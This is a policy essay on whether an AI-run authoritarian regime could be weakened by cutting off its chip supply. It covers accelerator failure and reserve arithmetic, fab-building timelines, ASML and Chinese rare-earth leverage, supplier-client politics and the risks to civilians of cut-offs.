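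If this is right, the Russian and Chinese records are a poor guide to what a regime could do. A thousand robots, doubling every year, would become a million in ten years. A state with few engineers could run millions of copies of an AI engineer, and a small population would no longer limit its industry.

Other researchers are less confident. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu considered nine objections to very rapid growth, including production bottlenecks. They thought most were unlikely to be decisive, but that high confidence in explosive growth was unwarranted. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people and institutions adapt slowly, which limits how quickly AI can change the economy. A ruler who could overrule regulators and shut down unions would remove some of these delays. Physical processes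 such as chemical reactions would still take time, so the physical objections are the ones to examine for chipmaking.

AI could probably do most of the chip design, because it can propose and simulate circuits on a computer. The state would need chip-design software, which it might have copied before the embargo or might have its AI systems write. According to CSIS, this software contains models of real manufacturing based on decades of experience. A new fab would have to produce its own data for these models, because simulations of TSMC's process would be wrong for another fab.

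AI could speed up the design of a lithography machine, but someone would still have to grind the mirrors, polish them, measure the errors and polish them again. Better instructions would reduce the number of failed attempts, though the state would still need a measuring instrument accurate enough to check the mirrors. If it could not import one, it would have to build one first.

**Pure materials.** Nata took years to go from passing a test to selling in volume, and a state making its own materials could face a similar delay. A fab will not risk a month's wafers on a new photoresist until many trial batches have behaved the same way. Some of that delay comes from commercial caution, which a desperate regime could drop if it accepted more ruined wafers.

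**Trial production.** Chipmakers learn by running wafers through hundreds of steps, testing the results and adjusting the recipe. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate by the bank JP Morgan that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend accelerator, compared with around three months at TSMC. A new fab that needed ten full rounds of trial and correction would spend almost seven years on them at SMIC's pace, or two and a half at TSMC's. Engineers can save time by testing a few steps separately and running many recipes at once. AI would help them choose better experiments, but the wafers for each round would still have to go through the machines.

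A simple calculation shows how far faster thinking could help. Suppose a project would take 15 years, of which nine go on design and analysis and six on construction, processing and testing. If AI makes the thinking 100 times as fast, the project takes

9 ÷ 100 + 6 ≈ 6.1 years

Even infinitely fast thinking could not bring this below six. That figure depends heavily on the invented split, and better plans would probably shorten the physical part as well. But a regime should not expect a hundredfold gain in engineering to make building a fab a hundred times faster.

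Robots that build robots need motors, magnets, gears, sensors and chips. Forethought's doubling time is for an industry that can make all of these. An isolated state would at first be unable to make some of them, and a single missing part would stop the growth. If it had 10,000 robots and enough imported robot hands to build another 10,000, its robot population could double once. After that, the state would have to make the hands itself or stop adding robots.

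An AI workforce also needs accelerators, so a regime that uses all 3,500 of its accelerators to watch its people has none left to run AI engineers. If software keeps improving as quickly as in recent years, policing will need fewer chips, freeing some for industry. But a state that imported only enough chips for control would start with far less AI labour than Forethought's argument assumes. Small importers lack the chips and factories that the United States and China could use to test the theory.

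### Decay against domestic output

A regime under a complete cut-off is in a race. Its imported accelerators are failing, and it has to begin making its own before too few are left. If it makes g accelerators a year and a share λ of its N working ones fail, its stock changes at the rate

change per year = g − λ × N

To keep 3,500 accelerators running at a 9% annual failure rate, the regime needs 315 new chips a year, or 630 if home-made ones are half as fast. Until production starts, it has to replace failed chips from its spares. The table gives the number of accelerators it must own when imports stop, assuming it runs only 3,500 at a time and stores the rest safely.

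| Years until domestic production | At 9% failures a year | At 20% failures a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 5,100 | 7,000 |
| 10 | about 6,700 | 10,500 |
| 15 | about 8,200 | 14,000 |

Even the largest of these reserves would cost under $500 million at the H100's launch price. A regime with such a reserve could therefore wait a long time for its own chip industry, and might never need one. Without spares, it would fall below its threshold within months, before anyone could build a fab.

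But if opponents with better AI raised the threshold at the 30% continuous rate used in the wear model, it would grow from 3,500 accelerators to about 70,000 after ten years. To keep up, the regime would have to produce more than 27,000 accelerators that year. No plausible reserve would meet that need for long, and only a state with a large chip industry could make so many.

Domestic production can also decay, because a fab full of foreign machines needs foreign spare parts, which an embargo can cut off. Suppose a regime has exactly 3,500 accelerators when imports stop, and a fab that can make 1,000 a year. If the fab's output shrinks at a continuous rate of 20% a year as its machines fail, it will make about 5,000 chips in total. The regime will stay above its threshold for almost 12 years, about as long as if it had started with 10,000 accelerators and no fab. If it could make the spare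 parts too, it could stay above the threshold indefinitely.

China is in a version of this second race. Its fabs depend on machines that ASML may lose permission to service, and Chinese engineers already keep some older ones running with unofficial parts. Suppose a complete ban on parts and servicing began at the end of 2026 and SMIC's advanced capacity shrank at the same 20% rate. SMIC's capacity would fall from 60,000 wafers a month to about 10,000 by 2035, the AI Futures Project's median date for a viable Chinese machine. Replacing a 9% annual loss in the hypothetical regime of 1.4 billion people would take about 23,000 wafers a year, even if only 12% of the dies worked. SMIC could still process five times that many, but CXMT's memory lines, which also rely on foreign tools, would have to keep running too.

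## Which states hold the lever, over whom and to what end

A regime in the United States would be the hardest for foreign suppliers to bring down, because it would start with about 72% of the world's AI computing power. The worked estimate, scaled from 10 million people to 340 million, gives a sufficiency threshold of about 270,000 H100-equivalents, and the country has roughly 11 million. If all foreign deliveries stopped and American fabs made nothing, that stock would take about 41 years to fall to the threshold at a 9% annual failure rate. If the need also grew at the 30% rate used in the wear model, it would still take more than nine years. Private companies own most of these chips and use them for other work, so the ruler would have to take over the chips and accept the economic damage.

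Other states could still make it hard for the regime to get new and better chips, which would matter if it were competing with China.

| Supplier | What it could withhold | What the United States has at home |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | advanced processors and packaging | one TSMC fab in production, more under construction |
| South Korea | high-bandwidth memory | Micron, which makes much of its memory in Asia |
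| Netherlands | EUV machines and servicing | machines already installed, while parts last |
| Japan | photoresist and coating machines | a few smaller makers |
| China | magnets, battery materials, gallium | plants for about 10% of magnet demand |

TSMC's investment in Arizona has reduced the first of these dependences, but only for one step of production. Its first fab there has made 4 nm chips in volume since late 2024, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). That process is advanced enough for the processors in Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators. The newer Vera Rubin chips need a 3 nm process, which TSMC aims to start in Arizona in the second half of 2027. Chen reported in July that TSMC would start installing machines for it at the end of 2026 (*TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, 2026). The site will eventually have 12 fabs, at least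 two of them for packaging, according to Deutscher (*TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure*, 2026). But TSMC began early work on the first packaging plant only in 2026. Until it opens, accelerators with Arizona processors will depend on packaging elsewhere, mainly in Taiwan. They also need memory, which comes mostly from South Korea.

These suppliers would have to expect retaliation. Taiwan buys American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion, and South Korea has American troops on its soil. If either refused to sell chips to a regime in Washington, it might lose that protection, and Taiwan could then lose its independence.

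### Can a smaller supplier bargain with a larger state?

Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* advises middle-sized countries to become the best in the world at some part of the AI supply chain, because a country that others need is less likely to face coercion. It also recommends formal agreements in which friendly states guarantee one another access to AI. Its model is the International Energy Agency, which industrial countries set up after the 1973 oil crisis. The agency's members must keep emergency oil reserves and act together when supplies fail.

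ASML should be the best case for this strategy, since nobody else makes EUV machines. Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints* tests the strategy through interviews with former American and Dutch officials about their negotiations between 2022 and 2024. Washington wanted the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling its older immersion DUV machines to China.

At first sight, the Dutch did quite well. Washington restricted its own makers of chipmaking equipment in October 2022, before the Dutch had agreed to anything, and an American official called this a "down payment". The two governments made a deal in January 2023, but the Dutch manufacturer ASML went on shipping the machines to China for another year. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023.

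Dylan concludes that the Dutch had little leverage. The two sides had agreed the timetable in advance, and the Dutch revoked ASML's licences soon after Washington complained about how much it was shipping. The United States could have used the foreign direct product rule from the start. One former official called it a "pistol on the table". The Biden administration held back mainly because it valued its alliances, and no American interviewee mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation. ASML also depends on the United States, where a subsidiary in San Diego builds the light source for its EUV machines, so a Dutch refusal to sell could have ruined the company.

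Dylan concludes from the case that a middle power has real leverage over a larger state if three conditions hold: the larger state cannot easily replace what the middle power supplies, the larger state would lose more from a cut-off, and the middle power can withstand retaliation for long enough. The Netherlands met only the first of these conditions.

The interviews covered one negotiation, and former officials may exaggerate how much control their side had. The Dutch were also bargaining over machine sales, a weak reason to risk a national champion. They might accept much larger losses to oppose a dictatorship in Washington. But concern for alliances held Washington back, and such a regime would probably care less about them.

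A coalition of chip suppliers would do only a little more damage than one member could do alone, because an accelerator needs a processor, memory and packaging, and is unusable if any of them is missing. The coalition would also protect its members, since Washington would find it harder to punish four allies at once than one.

### China's rare-earth controls

In 2025 China came much closer to meeting all three conditions. In April, during a trade war over American tariffs, it began requiring a licence to export seven rare-earth elements and the magnets that contain them. The elements include dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets keep their strength when hot. The rule covered sales to every country, so it affected European and Asian companies as well as American ones.

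China's magnet exports fell 51% between March and April, according to a Wood Mackenzie figure in Batteries International's *EV production facing dead end as China tightens rare earths grip* (2025). By early June, car-parts makers in Europe had applied for hundreds of licences and received only about a quarter. Fortune's *How China's embrace of rare earth export controls is hitting the global* (2025) reports that some of them closed production lines, that Suzuki stopped making certain models and that Ford shut its Explorer plant in Chicago for a week in May. In mid-June, Ford's chief executive still described the supply as "hand-to-mouth", according to Bloomberg's *Ford CEO Says Rare Earth Supply Is ‘Day to Day’* (2025). A German importer quoted in *China’s rare earth export curbs hit the auto industry worldwide* saw no solution for three years except an agreement with Beijing.

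Factories felt the controls within weeks because they use up magnets in production, and many had only a few weeks' supply. Cars already on the road kept running. A regime with a finished fleet of robots would likewise be able to keep using it, but one still building its fleet would run short of magnets, as Ford did.

In October 2025 China extended its export controls to five more elements and some processing equipment and battery materials, and claimed control over foreign products in which Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the value, as Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* explains. Washington threatened a 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Within a month Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea and agreed to a truce.

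China paused the October controls for a year, and agreed to buy soybeans and act against the chemicals used to make fentanyl. In return, the United States dropped the threatened tariff and extended a pause on others, according to Fortune (2025). It also suspended its Affiliates Rule, which applied export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China's October measures had included a similar rule, according to the law firm Jones Day (2025). Chinese pressure helped to suspend an American export control, though Beijing made concessions too.

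FDD's *China Pauses Some Rare Earth Export Curbs While Retaining Levers of Control* (2025), from an American think tank hawkish on China, argues that Beijing kept its strongest measures. The record since then supports this. The law firm Pillsbury found that the truce did not change the April licences, and China has extended the pauses by only two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) and Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) lists the elements.

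| Chinese control | Announced | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for seven rare earths and their magnets | April 2025 | in force |
| Five more rare earths, equipment, battery materials, foreign-made goods | October 2025 | on hold until 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | December 2024 | on hold until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use goods for the American military | December 2024 | in force |

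The last row matters most for a regime in Washington, because its army would be the buyer. A fleet of patrol drones scaled from the worked example would number 340,000 and contain about 20 tonnes of magnets, which American plants could supply. A million walking robots with 3 kilograms of magnets each would need 3,000 tonnes, and the ruler would probably have to take magnets from carmakers. China could therefore slow the building of a robot army. However, the concessions it won in 2025 were on tariffs and export rules, and making them did not threaten anyone's hold on power.

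### What is left to withhold from Beijing

A supplier can threaten to withhold only what it still sells. A regime in China would already lack EUV machines and most of Nvidia's best chips, and could probably replace its own accelerators as they wore out. Foreign suppliers would still sell it mainly servicing, spare parts and photoresist for its fabs. A ban on these would take years to reduce the regime's stock of hardware, while Beijing could retaliate within weeks by restricting magnet exports.

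The United States has also begun to allow some chip sales to China again. In January 2026 the Commerce Department started judging licence applications for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case, after previously refusing nearly all of them (BIS, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Renewed sales give the United States a supply it can cut off, but they also add to China's reserve. In the worked estimate, every 100,000 H200s would cover the regime's replacement needs for about a year.

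### Would Washington and Beijing act together against an importer?

An importer with no chip industry is much more exposed than one with its own, if the United States and China both refuse to supply it. The Netherlands has little direct power over such an importer, because a state with no fabs doesn't buy lithography machines.

Suppose each of the two powers gains 4 if both refuse to sell, because the regime weakens and others are less tempted to copy it. A power that sells alone gains 6, from the sale and a grateful client, while the other gets nothing. If both sell, each gains 2. Each power does better by selling whatever the other does, so both sell and get 2 instead of 4. The numbers are invented, but they show how two governments that dislike a regime might both supply it. If the regime threatens both of them, for example by attacking foreign computer networks, refusing together might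 be worth more than 6 to each, and the result could change.

Rival states have backed the same embargo before. In 1977 the United States, the Soviet Union and China all voted in the UN Security Council for an arms embargo on South Africa. The embargo pushed the apartheid government to expand its own arms industry, and white minority rule lasted until 1994.

The United States and China talk often enough that they could agree on a joint embargo, but each currently uses its controls mainly against the other. In Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026), but they left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Three days earlier Washington had announced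 its rule on remote access to chips, and Beijing expressed "strong dissatisfaction" with it (Ganglani, *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*, 2026).

The Commerce Secretary chose the five countries on the same rule's list because chips sold there might be diverted elsewhere, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). A small state that used AI to police its own people but resold no chips would not meet that test.

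### Restraining a ruler or keeping a client

A supplier state might prefer to keep the regime in power. A ruler who depends on its chips has reason to vote with it at the United Nations, lend it a military base or sell it minerals cheaply. Automated rule could make such a ruler more attractive as a client, because the supplier is less likely to lose control of machines that need its licences and parts than of an army, which may mutiny and change sides. The ruler would then answer to the supplier but not to the population.

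Gupta (2026), in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, suggests that a patron could punish a client without cutting it off, by having the supplier slow the service, make the model slightly less accurate or offer an older version. She calls this a "soft kill switch". The client might not be able to tell the punishment from a fault, and the supplier could deny it. She gives no confirmed case of this happening to an army, but governments have openly influenced what companies supply. In 2026, for example, the satellite firm Planet Labs withheld images of Iran and the surrounding war zone at the White House's request.

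People can't count on a company to refuse a government's demands either. In March 2026 the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company wanted to keep its model out of mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Gupta notes that OpenAI stepped in within hours. Anthropic could at least go to an American court, which a foreign customer would find much harder.

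A patron that changes its mind can end a client's rule quickly. In 1989 the Soviet Union had more than 300,000 soldiers in East Germany, and Mikhail Gorbachev kept them in their barracks while crowds filled the streets. The Berlin Wall opened that November, and the communists lost a free election the following March. East Germany's own security forces also held back, so the loss of Soviet support may not have been enough by itself. A regime with obedient machines and several years of spare parts would be in a stronger position than East Germany's was.

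Suppliers also have a financial motive. In January 2026 Trump put a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips that enter the United States on their way to foreign customers, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). If that tariff applied to 3,500 chips at the H100's launch price, the US Treasury would earn about $30 million. That is trivial for a large state, but the chipmaker would earn four times as much and could lobby for the licence.

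### Might AI-enabled coups come first in poorer countries?

Some people who worry about AI and concentrated power expect the first AI-enabled coups in countries that use advanced AI but do not make it. A developer may follow every law at home while its product helps someone seize power abroad. A small domestic group may offer a foreign company or government mining rights or a military alliance in exchange for help. Once the state runs on a foreign model, its citizens cannot easily replace that model. If a coup succeeds, others can copy its methods.

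Past cases partly support this. In 1954 the CIA organised the overthrow of Guatemala's elected president, whose land reform had taken land from the American-owned United Fruit Company. The company had lobbied for action, though historians disagree about how much this mattered compared with the US government's fear of communism. In 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei technicians had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, which Huawei denied. Uganda's president is still in office, but Zambia's president lost an election in 2021 and stepped down, so any such help was not enough to keep him in power.

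A mining company could afford to buy the accelerators. By the worked estimate, a country of 5 million people would need about 1,750, which would cost about $60 million at the H100's launch price. The company might consider that a fair price for a large concession.

Companies' terms sometimes protect people abroad as well as at home. Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons was not limited to their use against Americans, and Microsoft withdrew services from an Israeli unit that was monitoring Palestinians. Robots able to replace soldiers will also probably reach rich countries first, because they will be expensive and scarce. An early coup in a poor country could use AI to help a few hundred loyal soldiers find and arrest opponents. Ruling for years without loyal soldiers would be harder, and the ruler would need a foreign backer to keep sending machines. Although that backer could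 do more than anyone else to remove the ruler, it would have the least reason to try.

### Conditions before delivery

A supplier has the most influence before it delivers. Washington's May 2026 guidance on chip sales to Chinese companies abroad did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had, or suppliers to stop servicing those chips, according to The Standard's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms*.

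A supplier state could keep its influence for longer by delivering in instalments. Suppose a regime needs at least 3,500 accelerators and 9% of its stock fails each year. If it receives 10,000 at once, it would take about 12 years to fall to that minimum after a cut-off. If it receives 3,850, a reserve of 10%, and then only enough each year to replace failures, it would take about one year. The supplier could also insist on regular inspections or, once they are available, on chips with renewable licences.

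Approved customers already accept some conditions. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) says H200 sales must meet security requirements. But a buyer can overstate its needs or hide a second order, and a supplier that insists on strict terms may lose the sale to one that does not. The supplier also has to anticipate the danger while the buyer is still an ordinary government, perhaps an elected one. Imposing the same terms on every customer would be easier than guessing which of them will become a dictatorship.

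Some proposals to protect smaller countries from foreign pressure would weaken this lever. Gupta wants contracts that stop AI companies from unilaterally ending service during a war, and a proposal in Just Security would have governments guarantee one another access. A ruler who seized power would inherit these protections. They could be made to lapse after a coup, with an outside body deciding whether one had taken place. The African Union already suspends member states after unconstitutional changes of government. But a ruler who came to power legally and gradually automated the police might never trigger such a clause.

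### Harm to civilians and the danger of war

Hospitals, banks and power companies may use the same clouds and chips as the police. Suppose a state has 10,000 accelerators, with 3,500 used for surveillance of the population and 6,500 for civilian work. If 5,000 stop working, the ruler can keep 3,500 for the police and leave civilians with 1,500, which cuts civilian computing by 77% and policing by nothing. A supplier state trying to push the regime below the computing power it needs to keep control would therefore have to harm civilians first, and keep doing so after the harm became visible.

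A cloud cut-off can be more selective than a hardware embargo, because the provider can close a police account and leave a hospital's open. The regime could respond by running police work through the hospital's account. Gupta recommends that AI companies keep military and civilian work in separate buildings and under separate legal entities, because she is concerned about attacks as well as cut-offs. In 2026 Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates that served all kinds of customers. Separation would make a cut-off less harmful to civilians, so a ruler who feared one would want to keep the systems mixed.

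A threatened cut-off can also encourage a ruler to act before it takes effect. Chinese companies bought years of chipmaking supplies when they expected new controls. Japan responded to the oil embargo of 1941 with force. It had bought most of its oil from the United States and had reserves for less than two years, so its leaders could see that their navy would grow weaker each month. In December they attacked Pearl Harbor and set out to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. The embargo was not the only cause, since Japan was already at war in China.

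A regime whose accelerators will last 12 years has less reason to hurry than Japan had. But a regime whose opponents are quickly getting better AI might see its position worsen within months, and could attack a neighbour or seize foreign-owned data centres while its machines were still strong enough. If the supplier state made clear what would restore deliveries, the ruler would have an alternative to war.
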